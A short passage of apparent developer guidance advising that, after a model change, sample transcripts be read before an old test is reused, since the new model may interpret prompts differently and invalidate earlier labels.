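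After changing models, the developer should read a sample of the new transcripts before reusing the old test. The new model may interpret the same prompt differently, which could make the old labels wrong.
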